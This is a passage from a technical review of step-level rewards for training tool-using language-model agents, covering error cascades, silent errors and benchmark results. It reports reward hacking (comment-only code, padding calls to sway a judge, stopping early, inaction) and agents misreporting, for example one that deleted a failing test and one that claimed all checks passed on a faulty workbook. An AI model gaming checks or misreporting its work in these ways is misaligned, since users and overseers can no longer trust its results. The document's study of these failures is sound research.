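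The feedback had a large effect on the code, but Chapados and colleagues detected no change in correctness for any of the four models on any of the three sets of tasks. In one set, agents had to keep extending their own programs to meet new specifications, so early faults could easily cause later ones. On those tasks, the combined feedback cut the share of GPT-6 Luna's code complexity that was in functions with a complexity above 10 from about 70% to 1%. The share of hidden tests that its programs passed changed by −2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to +0.8.

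This is fairly good evidence that complex functions were not a major cause of failure in those tasks, but the intervals include gains or losses of several points. Agents can also lower the score by splitting one function into several without simplifying the program. The experiment also covered whole codebases rather than scripts that an agent writes once to get an answer. No published experiment appears to vary the length of such scripts while keeping the agent and the task the same. The evidence that over-complex scripts cause cascades in ordinary tool use therefore consists of case reports and uncontrolled comparisons.

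### Whether a crash means a wrong answer

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, trained a small model to solve competition mathematics with the help of Python. They then examined 960 responses to 60 problems. Of the correct responses, 39.4% contained code that had failed to run, and 36.0% of the wrong ones contained only code that had run. Their percentages give these approximate counts:

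| Code in the response | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it ran | 209 | 221 | 49% |
| Some of it failed | 136 | 394 | 26% |

A response with failed code was therefore about half as likely to be correct. Part of the gap is probably because harder problems lead to both more faulty code and more wrong answers. Wrong responses also contained more pieces of code on average (2.11 against 1.47), which gave them more chances to fail, although some of the extra pieces may have been written to fix earlier ones.

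Bai and colleagues suggest that error messages can help a model by making it reconsider its solution. Their figures only weakly support this. The last piece of code ran without error in 65.5% of correct responses, so the model ended with working code in only about 17 of the 136 correct responses that included failed code. In the other 119 or so, the last program failed but the model still answered correctly, perhaps from an earlier result or by working the problem out in text. Many of the crashes were harmless because the answer did not depend on the code that crashed.

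Results from software engineering agents also suggest that agents can often complete a task despite crashes. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) compared tasks in which agents met errors with tasks in which they did not. Blackbox AI had one of the larger gaps, solving 61.49% of the tasks with errors and 72.51% of those without. Success rates fell further as the number of errors rose, but harder tasks would also lead to both more errors and fewer solutions.

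In the financial study, at least 8.7% of the 23,186 calls returned an error. Agents still delivered a workbook in 539 of the 547 runs with a visible Python failure (98.5%). By subtraction, they did so in only about 78% of the remaining runs. Those remaining runs include some in which the agent never got as far as running code, so the difference does not mean that Python errors helped.

However, a delivered workbook can still contain many errors. In one run, Step 3.7 Flash twice made the same mistake with font styles, repaired it each time and printed "All final checks passed!" The finished workbook contained 14 spreadsheet errors and failed 13 of 22 basic checks. Lu and colleagues found no significant relation between error rate and overall score across the 24 agents, although that is too few agents to rule out a moderate one.

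Coca and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly. They corrected by hand the faults that had crashed programs written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then checked whether each program did what the user had asked. About 48% of GPT-4o's programs and about 25% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, so the fault behind the crash was all that had stopped them from working. The rest contained another error that the crash had hidden. If an agent had repaired only the fault described in the error message, those programs would have run without crashing but still failed to do what the user had asked.

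### Code that is too simple

A program can also fail because it leaves out something the task requires. In one of Coca and colleagues' tests, the user asked which of two coworkers would be on holiday for longer next month. The model's program ran without an error, but it added up all of their holidays instead of only next month's. Programs like this made up a larger share of failures among the stronger models in the study.

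*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a similar case in business software. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to handle orders, stock and staff requests by writing their own scripts. One task allowed purchases only from American vendors. The software stored each vendor's country, but the agent's script selected vendors whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". A Canadian company called Northern Supplies would have passed this filter.

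The correct filter needed only the country code and would have been shorter than the wrong one, so limiting the length of scripts would not have prevented this error. Checking the result, for instance by printing the country of each selected vendor, might have prevented it.

Agents sometimes remove such checks themselves. In one of the financial runs, MiniMax M3 wrote a test that stopped its program if certain rows did not match. When the test stopped the program, the agent deleted the test instead of finding the mismatch, and the finished workbook contained a wrong constant.

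Even a suitable program can mislead an agent that starts from a false belief. In another of Ivanov and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that damp boards must be in a fridge and searched the stock records for that location. There was no fridge, so the search correctly returned nothing, and the agent concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, when they were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock.

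## Training with step rewards that a program can check

The simplest step rewards come from a program that checks whether a tool call is valid and runs, or whether it matches a reference solution. *StepTool* (2024), an early method for tool use, rewarded each call for executing successfully and for contributing to the task. *ToolRL* (2025) gave partial credit for calls whose tools and arguments matched those in a reference solution. Most later studies report higher final scores, but only a few count wrong steps or repairs.

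### A reward in four parts

Kulkarni and colleagues developed TIER, which needs the tool definitions and the correct final answer but no reference solution. They trained Qwen3-8B to write all the calls for a task in a single turn, with a placeholder wherever one call needs the result of another. For the flight question, the model could write a booking call and then a weather call whose city is "the destination from the first call". Software runs the finished plan and scores it out of 10.

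| Part | What the program checks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The plan is well formed | 0 or 1 |
| Definitions | Tool names, argument names and argument types are right | 0 to 3 |
| Execution | Every call runs | 0 or 1 |
| Answer | The final result is correct | 0 or 5 |

Dividing the total by 10 gives a reward between 0 and 1. A badly formed plan scores 0. A plan loses all three points for definitions if even one tool name does not exist, and a quarter of a point for each mismatched argument name or type.

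A plan earns the execution point only if all its calls run. Kulkarni and colleagues argue against partial credit because a failed call makes the calls that depend on it useless. A six-call plan that fails on its last call therefore loses the same point as one that fails on its first, although it is much closer to working.

A plan with a silent error loses only the five points for the answer, so a plan that retrieves the weather in Oslo for the wrong month still earns a reward of 0.5.

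TIER also scores the whole plan once and gives every token the same advantage. If five calls are good and one is broken, training reinforces or discourages all six together. The reward is denser than a right-or-wrong score, but it does not assign credit to individual steps.

The step reward ranks failed plans against each other. Suppose seven plans in a group of eight name a tool that does not exist and score 0.1, while the eighth runs but gives the wrong answer and scores 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, the eighth plan gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven failures under an outcome reward. When no plan in the group is correct, training therefore reinforces a valid but wrong plan as strongly as it would a correct one.

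### A baseline with nothing to learn from

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on DepthBench, their own set of 1,710 requests and 163 working tools. The test requests used tools that the model had not seen in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

| Qwen3-8B | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
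| Untrained, three examples in the prompt | 85.25 | 72.12 | 59.55 | 69.57 | 57.50 | 50.25 |
| Outcome-only training | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolRL | 90.00 | 14.74 | 17.33 | 24.44 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90.00 | 90.00 |

Compounding errors cannot explain the very large difference between outcome-only training and TIER. A model that gets 94.38% of single calls right would complete about 89% of two-call chains if its errors were independent. With outcome-only training, the model completed 1.25% of them, so it had evidently not learned to write chains at all.

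The model trained with the outcome reward probably had almost no successes to learn from, since the untrained model solved none of the tasks with two or more dependent calls. On single calls, which the untrained model already got right about half the time, the same reward raised accuracy to 94%.

The row with three examples suggests that this was avoidable. With those examples in the prompt, the untrained model answered 79.56% of all the requests correctly, more than the models trained with outcome rewards (66.15%) or ToolRL (67.49%). It could already combine calls once it had seen how. If every task had a 50% success rate, more than 99% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. Outcome-only training might have done far better if it had started with examples in the prompt or a little fine-tuning on solved tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report that comparison, which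 would be the fairest test of their reward.

So the result mainly shows that checks on intermediate properties can get training started when the model never succeeds. But the choice of checks matters. Without the execution point, the reward still ranked failed plans, but accuracy was 14.74% at depth 2 and zero at depths 5 and 6. The results at high depth also depend on the training algorithm. Training with the full TIER reward and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gave 76% accuracy at depth 3 and 70% at depth 6.

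The differences were much smaller on BFCL v3, an established set of tool-calling tests from another group. TIER scored 68.92%, outcome-only training 66.30% and the untrained model 64.31%. This fits the same explanation, because the untrained model often succeeds on BFCL without help. On the multi-turn part, TIER scored 39.12%, outcome-only training 34.00% and the untrained model 33.38%.

All of these are final scores. In DepthBench, the model also writes its whole plan before it sees any result, so it cannot repair an error. If TIER reduced cascades there, it did so only by preventing wrong calls.

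### Valid solutions that do not match the reference

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute ToolRL's poor results to its reference solutions. In one of their examples, a user wants Japanese restaurants in San Diego with a rating above 4.2. The agent can filter by cuisine and rating in either order and get the same final list. If the reward is based on comparing the calls with a single reference sequence, only one order earns the full reward, so training discourages a correct solution.

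The problem should grow with depth, because longer tasks usually have more valid solutions. But ToolRL failed on 85% of tasks even at depth 2, where two calls in a simple chain can run in only one order, so valid alternatives probably don't explain all the failures. ToolRL may also have had trouble early in training, as outcome-only training did.

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser kind of matching for mathematics problems that a model solves with Python. It measures the similarity between the model's code and the reference code as twice the number of matching characters divided by their combined length. The reward for a step is this similarity, or 0 if the step is badly formed. The model's reasoning doesn't affect the score, so the model can reach the same code in different ways.

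A wrong program can match the reference text more closely than a correct one. If the reference is `total = sum(prices)`, the wrong line `total = max(prices)` has a similarity of about 0.89, while a correct loop that starts at zero and adds each price scores about 0.47. Within a group, this reward would reinforce the wrong line over the correct loop, even though the wrong line is a silent error.

### Training on a correct history

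DeepTool divides a reference run into separate exercises, one for each step, and gives each step its own reward. In the exercise for step 4, for example, the model reads the reference versions of steps 1 to 3 and writes only step 4. He and colleagues write that this effectively neutralises error propagation.

During training, a mistake in one exercise cannot affect another. When the trained model works on a new problem, though, its fourth step builds on its own first three, including any mistakes in them. Behaviour cloning is vulnerable to compounding errors for the same reason. The exercises can make each step more accurate when the earlier steps are correct, which would prevent some cascades, but they give the model no practice in dealing with the consequences of its own mistakes.

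He and colleagues partly address this by planting errors in the reference runs, with a probability of 10% in the fine-tuning data and 20% in the reinforcement learning data. Their software either corrupts a piece of code so that it fails or keeps the code and returns a fake fault such as a timeout. The reference run then continues with a repair. The examples they give are all visible errors, so the model learns to respond to error messages but doesn't learn to question results that look normal.

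Their 7-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen2.5, improved from 3.2% to 40.4% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Most of that gain came from fine-tuning on the reference runs, which alone reached 38.3%. Reinforcement learning with the similarity reward added an average of 4.9 percentage points across seven test sets, ranging from a gain of 14.3 to a loss of 4.1. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it added an average of 3.0 points. The main comparisons do not include outcome rewards applied to the same fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much the step scores helped. All the results measure only final accuracy, whereas a direct test of the claim about propagation would compare accuracy after a correct history with accuracy after the model's own history, as Noorain and colleagues did for simple tool calls.

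### Misread requests and miscopied values

*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does report where the errors occurred. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to use travel services such as hotel search and car rental. Results from live services change from day to day, so the researchers saved more than 100,000 real responses and replayed them during training.

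Half of the reward measures the individual calls. Each call earns credit for the right tool, the right argument names and types, exactly the right values, and successful execution. The other half measures the order of the calls, as the share of the reference calls that the model makes after all the calls they depend on. For example, to find the price of a hired car, an agent has to look up the user's location, search for cars nearby and then request the price of one of them. If it skips the search, its order score is one-third, because the search is missing and the price request depends on it. Calls that do not depend on each other can come in any order, which avoids one of the problems with strict matching.

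On 1,000 new requests averaging about three steps each, the gains differed greatly between models. The score counts correct turns from the start of each run until the first failure. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13.4% to 25.8%. Qwen3-8B improved from 34.4% to 36.4% in the best of four training settings and got worse in the other three. In a separate series of runs with different amounts of data, Qwen3-8B scored between 31.0% and 32.5% at the better learning rate, so the two-point gain may be due to chance. Qwen3-8B gained much more, from 37.5% to 52.1%, when it was trained and tested on the same 100 requests. This shows that the model can learn from the reward, but doesn't show that the skill carries over to new requests.

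Transfer to other tools looked better. After training on the travel services, Qwen3-8B's score on the BFCL v4 agent tasks, which involve web search and stored memory, rose from 10.5% to 16.1%.

The table shows the error rates for Qwen3-8B on the travel requests. The rates for argument values cover only calls to the right tool.

| Error | Untrained | Fine-tuned on reference runs | Trained with the graded reward |
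|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 15.0% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| Wrong value taken from the request | 14.7% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong value taken from an earlier result | 7.9% | 4.9% | 5.6% |

Models misread the user's request about twice as often as they made an error in passing a value from one call to the next. Cheng and colleagues conclude that propagation between calls is not the main bottleneck. The finding agrees with the number-chain experiments, in which models chose the wrong tool but did not miscopy numbers.

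The figures are better evidence of where errors start than of how often they cascade. They suggest that training should concentrate on the calls that depend most on understanding the request, but they do not show that cascades are rare. A misread date can still spoil every later call, and many runs stopped soon after an error, leaving few later calls for it to affect.

Training with the graded reward reduced both kinds of wrong value by about two percentage points, which is direct but modest evidence that it prevents these errors. Fine-tuning reduced errors in values passed between calls even more, but it lowered the overall score, partly because more runs stopped after choosing the wrong tool.

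Neither half of the reward worked alone. In the experiment with the same 100 requests, training only on the quality of individual calls lowered the score to 32.2%, and training only on their order left it at 37.5%. The reward for individual calls is an average over the calls the model makes, so leaving out a call doesn't lower it, and a model can earn a high reward by making one easy call and stopping. The model probably did this, since almost all its calls were valid but it made only 15.3% of the required ones. With the reward for order alone, about 90% of calls ran but only about 52% matched the reference.

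### Practising recovery

*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model on the situations its own mistakes create. The model first practises single decisions in the usual way, with partial credit for matching a reference call. When it makes a wrong call, the software adds that call and an error message to the history. The model then makes several new attempts from that point, and GRPO compares them with each other.

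A second model, with 32 billion parameters, writes the error messages for calls that are well formed but wrong. It receives both the wrong call and the correct one, and must write a realistic message without giving away the answer. Two people checked 100 of its messages and judged that 96% did not give away the answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured recovery separately from error-free success. Their *recovery rate* is the share of runs with at least one execution error that eventually succeed. On the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, untrained Qwen3-8B recovered in about 20% of such runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 recovered in more than half.

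| Model | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | With recovery practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.80% | 17.12% | 20.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.37% | 36.38% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.75% | 42.75% | 46.75% |

For the 8B model, practice raised the recovery rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The share of tasks solved without any error rose by 1.75 points. If that share is measured over all runs, preventing errors accounts for about 1.75 of the 4.0 points gained overall, and recovering from them accounts for the other 2.25.

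The extra attempts also require more computation, but that does not explain the gain, because ordinary GRPO scored 41.75% with the same number of updates, slightly less than in its shorter run. Dr. GRPO, which calculates advantages differently, was a stronger baseline and reached 44.88% without any recovery practice.

In one file-management task, the untrained model repeated an invalid command until the conversation broke down. The model trained with ordinary GRPO invented an argument that the command did not accept. The model trained with recovery practice searched for the missing file and then continued from its actual location.

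Much of the benefit depends on the error messages being specific. When every wrong call received the same general message, the 8B model scored 44.00%, only 1.25 points above ordinary GRPO. The specific messages contain information that the larger model derived from the correct call, even if they do not reveal that call directly.

They also turn silent errors into visible ones. If the model requested the wrong month during training, it would receive an error message, whereas a real booking tool would return the Oslo flight. The experiment is good evidence that training can improve recovery from errors the software reports, but it doesn't show that a model learns to notice a wrong result that comes without a warning.

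### When outcome-only training breaks down

A step reward can look better than it is if the outcome-only model it is compared with has failed for an unrelated reason. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied such a failure in two small models. Each model earned a reward of 1 only if it got everything right in a whole conversation with several tool calls. With GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 3.5% to 0%, and Qwen3-1.7B from 12.5% to 1.5%.

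The models could still use tools, but training had greatly increased the probability of certain control tokens, which mark where a tool call or a turn begins and ends. The collapsed 1.5B model often opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn. On a different set of tool tasks, it scored 0% in the format it was trained on, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. In another format, it scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. The collapse therefore had little to do with errors spreading from one call to the next.

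Zhang and colleagues also used multi-turn tasks from BFCL, but in their study Qwen3-1.7B did not collapse under ordinary GRPO. They trained the model on single decisions with partial credit, which may have kept training stable. The studies also differed in training data and prompt format, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Hao and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse. Showing the model hints during practice did not help, nor did mixing correct runs into each group. Alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning worked much better. The two models reached 20.0% and 23.25% when fine-tuned on correct solutions to tasks they had failed. They reached 25.75% and 19.5% when the fine-tuning data also included GPT-5-mini's written analysis of each step in their runs.

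These analyses identify wrong steps in words instead of scores. Compared with training on correct solutions alone, adding the analyses helped the smaller model but not the larger one. Fine-tuning also made the models dependent on one format. On the other set of tool tasks, which used an unfamiliar format, the 1.5B model scored 12.0% with the analyses and 8.75% without them, both well below its score before fine-tuning. The study measured only final success, so any effect on recovery is unknown.

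### Different scores within one run

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to parts of a run. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan with several stages, such as finding the cause of a bug, fixing the bug and testing the fix. Each stage has conditions that should hold when it ends. Programs check some of these conditions, partly in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and a language model judges the conditions that require interpretation.

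Every step in a stage receives the same basic reward, which combines the result of the run with the result of the stage.

| Result of the run | Stage conditions met | Stage conditions not met |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A step in a successful run therefore always has a higher basic reward than one in a failed run, and among steps in failed runs, those from good stages have a higher basic reward than the rest. A program also checks for useless actions, such as repeating a command or running one that does nothing. These steps get a reward of −1 or lower, even in a successful run.

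The method uses these detailed rewards only if all the runs in a group fail or at least 75% of them succeed. In other groups, the outcomes alone provide enough contrast. The method compares each step with steps from the same stage of other runs, so that a search for the cause of a bug is not judged against a test of the repair.

The experiments used models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, the smaller model improved from 44.0% to 64.2%. The larger model rose only from 83.0% to 84.2% on that benchmark, but it improved from 69.6% to 77.3% on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. These gains include the effect of the outcome reward.

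A shorter experiment compared the 9B model's training with outcome-only GRPO over 30 updates on software repair. The detailed rewards produced steady improvement. Outcome-only training improved for 15 updates, then lost nearly all its gains by the 20th. The difference is encouraging, but it may be partly because the extra rewards stabilised training, rather than because they gave better credit to particular steps.

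Wang and colleagues also scored the stages of one difficult task as training of the 27B model progressed. The agent passed two of eight stages before any updates, four of seven after 40 updates and five of six after 80, then solved the task after 120. The stage scores showed progress that the outcome reward did not. But this was one selected task, and the scores came from the same system that had trained the model. The main results are again final success rates and don't include a count of errors that spread from one stage to another.

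### Earning the reward without doing the work

Passing any check that a program can make may be easier for a model than doing the task. In *CodeDance* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images by writing code, models earned a reward for using tools when their code contained only comments. Python ignores comments, so this code runs without an error and does nothing.

Kulkarni and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem when they rewarded execution but did not check tool names and arguments. The model sent most requests to a few tools that nearly always ran, whether or not they could answer the question. Accuracy on single calls was 87.29%, compared with 94.38% for outcome-only training. The researchers also assigned half of TIER's total points to the correct answer because, with a lower weight, the model converged on valid plans with wrong answers.

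A model can also increase its reward by making extra calls. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for useless actions, the agent learned to print messages and repeat harmless commands, which led the judge to credit it with meeting the conditions for a stage. It made 18.7% more tool calls than with the penalty, and its success rate on software repair was 49.4% instead of 56.0%. A mild penalty might not have been enough. If a needless call adds 0.1 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 0.05, the model still gains by making it.

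Penalties can cause the opposite problem. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found that models trained only to avoid penalties learned to do nothing, and their success rate fell to zero in every repetition. They set four conditions for a useful penalty:

- It applies to a specific action that a program can recognise, not to a lack of progress.
- The outcome reward remains the main reason to complete the task.
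- The model earns credit for the correct alternative, such as verifying a customer's identity before making a change.
- The model can find that alternative early in training and cannot easily fake it.

The KAT-Coder team's criterion for complex commands meets the first condition reasonably well, since it targets a recognisable action.

Li and Shi also explain when extra rewards can help a method such as GRPO. If O is the outcome reward, Φ is the extra reward and β is its weight, the variance of the total reward R within a group is:

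Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every run fails, O is constant and only the middle term remains, so the extra reward helps only if it differs between runs. A reward for reaching a subgoal has no effect if no run reaches it. A penalty for a common mistake usually works from the start, because only some runs make the mistake.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the "safe" tools in the TIER experiment showed.

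On TerminalBench, Li and Shi combined the outcome reward with a penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per run, compared with 3.71 after outcome-only training. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so it was not avoiding penalties through inaction. Its success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% after outcome-only training, a difference within the normal variation between repetitions.

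This is clear evidence of prevention, because the researchers counted the wrong actions directly. But they deliberately chose rules that do not determine whether the agent completes its task. Step rewards can train an agent to avoid errors that a program can detect, but the agent may still fail just as often because of other errors.

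## Training with step rewards from a learned judge

A learned judge reads the user's request, the tool call and the result together, so it may catch silent errors that pass a program's checks. But when the judge scores a step wrongly, the agent learns from that wrong score too.

### Where learned scores come from

Human labels are the most direct source of training data for the judge, and Lightman and colleagues used them for mathematics. They are slow and expensive to collect, so they usually describe runs from an earlier version of the agent. As the agent trains, it starts making mistakes that the labelled examples don't contain. People also disagree about where a run went wrong, as the attempts to mark decisive errors showed.

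A stronger model can label far more runs. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged whether each tool call in 10,000 runs helped with the task and whether it was well made. A call scored 1 only if both were true. People checked 100 runs and found each kind of judgement correct 89% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake never fell on the same call, about 22% of calls would have at least one wrong judgement.

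This judge reads the whole run, including what happened after each step, so it may mark down a sensible search just because the search engine found nothing. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The judge that labelled its training data also had the correct answer. The judge's labels matched those of Claude Opus 4.7 on 91% of final answers and 77% of searches, but on only 56% of steps that contained nothing but reasoning. The kappa for those steps was 0.12, little better than chance. They made up only 0.5% of the training data, so the low agreement matters little for PRO-Step, but it would matter for an agent that often reasons without making a tool call.

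Developers can score a step without asking for an opinion by continuing the run from that step many times and measuring how often it succeeds, as in Math-Shepherd. This estimate gives credit to bad steps that the agent can recover from, and it is noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, the typical error with eight continuations is about 18 percentage points. Ordinary logs are a poor substitute for new continuations because, as *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, they record only the call that the agent made, not what would have followed a different one.

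Step scores can also come from comparisons between whole runs, without step labels. These *implicit* scores introduce a different kind of error, because the comparison does not show which step made one run better.

### A reward model for tool calls

Ma and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's labels to train a small judge, the Tool-call Reward Model. It reads a run up to the result of a call and estimates the probability s that the call deserves a 1. The agent then earns a reward at the end of every call and another at the end of its answer:

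reward for a call = α × s

reward for the answer = 1 if correct, 0 if not

The weight α keeps the rewards for calls from outweighing the reward for a correct answer. With α at 0.05, five perfect calls add a total of 0.25, a quarter of the reward for a correct answer.

The researchers tested the judge with GRPO and with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method that trains a second network to predict future reward. The agents either answered questions with a search tool or solved mathematics problems with Python. The table shows average accuracy in each case.

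| Task and size of agent | Training method | Outcome reward only | With call scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3 billion parameters | PPO | 32.75% | 34.93% |
| Search, 3 billion | GRPO | 42.33% | 43.49% |
| Search, 7 billion | PPO | 37.94% | 39.95% |
| Search, 7 billion | GRPO | 46.90% | 48.62% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | PPO | 41.47% | 43.49% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 43.18% | 45.42% |
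| Mathematics, 7 billion | PPO | 51.76% | 53.35% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | GRPO | 52.19% | 53.70% |

The call scores gave small gains in all eight comparisons, between 1.2 and 2.2 points. In a test with a wider range of tools, such as library and travel services, the score rose from 39.71 to 43.28.

The gain depends on the weight given to the step rewards, however. For the 3-billion-parameter search agent trained with PPO, weights of 0.01 and 0.3 gave 32.17% and 30.56%, both below the 32.75% from outcome-only training. Ma and colleagues chose the weight of 0.05 using results on the same test questions, so the reported gain for that agent is probably somewhat too high.

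The definition of a good call also mattered. When the judge scored only whether a call was well made, the agent learned that any well-formed search earned a reward, whether or not it needed the information. It made almost four searches per question, and its accuracy fell to 31.07%. Scoring only whether a call was necessary gave 32.29%, also slightly worse than using no call scores.

In one example, training with the judge's scores seems to have helped the agent avoid over-complex code. The task was to multiply 13 expressions containing complex numbers and find the remainder after dividing the product by 1,000. The agent trained only on outcomes used an algebra library to simplify the exact product, which took too long, so the program returned nothing. It ran the same code again and then made up the answer 336. The agent trained with call scores multiplied the numbers directly and got the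 correct answer, 321.

The two programs are about the same length, so the problem was a needlessly hard calculation, not a long script. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes penalises long scripts. It marked down a geometry program because much of the code was unused, even though the output was right. However, Ma and colleagues selected the two programs as an example and did not count how often each agent's code failed.

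### How a judge can teach an agent to make fewer calls

The Tool-call Reward Model scored later calls in a run lower than earlier ones. Ma and colleagues attribute this to cascading errors, which make later calls less reliable. The pattern caused problems when they used the standard form of GRPO for step rewards, which compares each call with all the others in the group.

For example, suppose two runs on the same question make three calls each.

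| | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, score from the judge | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Run B, score from the judge | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Run A, compared with all six calls | +1.35 | +0.34 | −0.68 |
| Run B, compared with all six calls | +0.85 | −0.17 | −1.69 |
| Run A, compared with the same turn | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Run B, compared with the same turn | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Comparing each call with all six penalizes even the better of the two third calls. The agent can avoid this penalty by stopping after two calls, even if it doesn't have enough information to answer. This is a form of reward hacking, and it doesn't fix the cause of the low scores.

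Ma and colleagues addressed this by comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. The agent then made 2.72 searches per question instead of 2.36, and accuracy rose from 41.18% to 42.47%. Late calls no longer lose reward just for being late, but the last calls of a long run may have nothing to be compared with. If only one run in the group makes a fourth call, that call's score is the average for its turn, so its advantage is zero.

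### Scores derived from whole runs

In iStar, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, no one labels individual steps. A second language model, the scorer, trains alongside the agent on pairs of runs in which one did better than the other. The score for a step is:

r = β log(π_scorer / π_agent)

Here π_scorer and π_agent are the probabilities that the scorer and the agent (as it was when it produced the run) give to the step, and β is a constant set at 0.05. A step gets a positive score if the scorer gives it a higher probability than the agent did. For example, if the agent gave the correct month a probability of 50% and the scorer gives it 60%, the score is about +0.009. The small size doesn't matter, because the method later divides the scores by their spread.

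The scorer's training minimises the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(R_better − R_worse)

R is the sum of the step scores in a run, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the better run's total rises above the worse run's. Training therefore raises the scores of all steps in the better run and lowers those in the worse one. Over many pairs, steps that are equally common in good and bad runs end up with scores near zero, while steps that occur mainly in good runs get positive scores.

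The scorer credits steps for being associated with successful runs, whether or not they caused the success. If the Oslo run ranks below the Lisbon run, the training loss falls just as much when the scorer lowers the score of the Oslo weather call as when it lowers the score of the booking call. Only other runs can show which call was at fault, such as runs that got the same Oslo record and then rechecked the date. The scorer might also reward a harmless habit that is common in successful runs.

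Liu and colleagues tested iStar on a simulated shopping website, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and open-ended conversations with another model. On the first two, they compared it with RLOO, which uses only the outcome of each run and measures it against the average outcome of the other runs in its group.

| Task | Outcome reward only | iStar |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, success rate | 77.4% | 86.5% |
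| Box puzzle, success rate | 86.3% | 91.7% |
| Hard conversations with itself, score out of 10 | 7.92 | 8.06 |
| Hard conversations with GPT-4o, score out of 10 | 6.68 | 7.16 |

The conversation results come from training with GRPO and a different base model. Those gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%, not the 14% and 48% that Liu and colleagues report. The gains on the first two tasks are larger. On the shopping site, however, GiGPO, which compares steps taken from identical situations, reached 84.1% without a learned scorer. Its difference from iStar is within the variation between training runs.

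The box puzzle is a good test for cascades because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Fewer such pushes would be clear evidence that step rewards prevent cascades, but Liu and colleagues did not count them. They found that runs became shorter as success rates rose, which could mean that the agent made fewer wrong moves or just fewer unnecessary ones.

### Combining step scores with the result of the run

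The method of combining step scores with the outcome reward can matter as much as the scores themselves. iStar calculates one advantage from the outcomes and another from the step scores, then adds the two. When Liu and colleagues instead added the step scores to the outcome reward before calculating a single advantage, success on the shopping site was 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for two separate advantages and 76.6% for outcomes alone. Each figure comes from one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

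*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for training many kinds of agents, uses a simpler sum. A judge reads each action and what happened next, and votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). The reward for the step is the outcome of the run plus the average vote. The method then compares this reward with those for steps at the same position in other runs of the task.

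If the outcome is 0 or 1, this sum can rank a step in a failed run above one in a successful run. A step judged good in a failed run gets 0 + 1 = 1, and a step judged bad in a successful run gets 1 − 1 = 0. This is useful if the judge is right, but it gives the judge a lot of influence. Lean4AgenticRL, the method that divides a run into stages, always gives steps in successful runs the higher basic reward.

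Comparing steps by position also assumes that steps at the same position do similar jobs. In the flight example, one run's second step might be the weather call, while another's might be a repeated booking lookup after a mistake. The repeated lookup could look worse than the weather call just because its run is further behind. Wang and colleagues chose this method because the states of real computer systems rarely match closely enough to group steps any other way.

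A tool-using agent trained with both step and outcome rewards scored 0.25 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.19 when trained with outcome rewards alone. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. An agent that operates a graphical interface scored 0.33 instead of 0.31, but on tasks it had trained on. These results provide little evidence about cascading errors.

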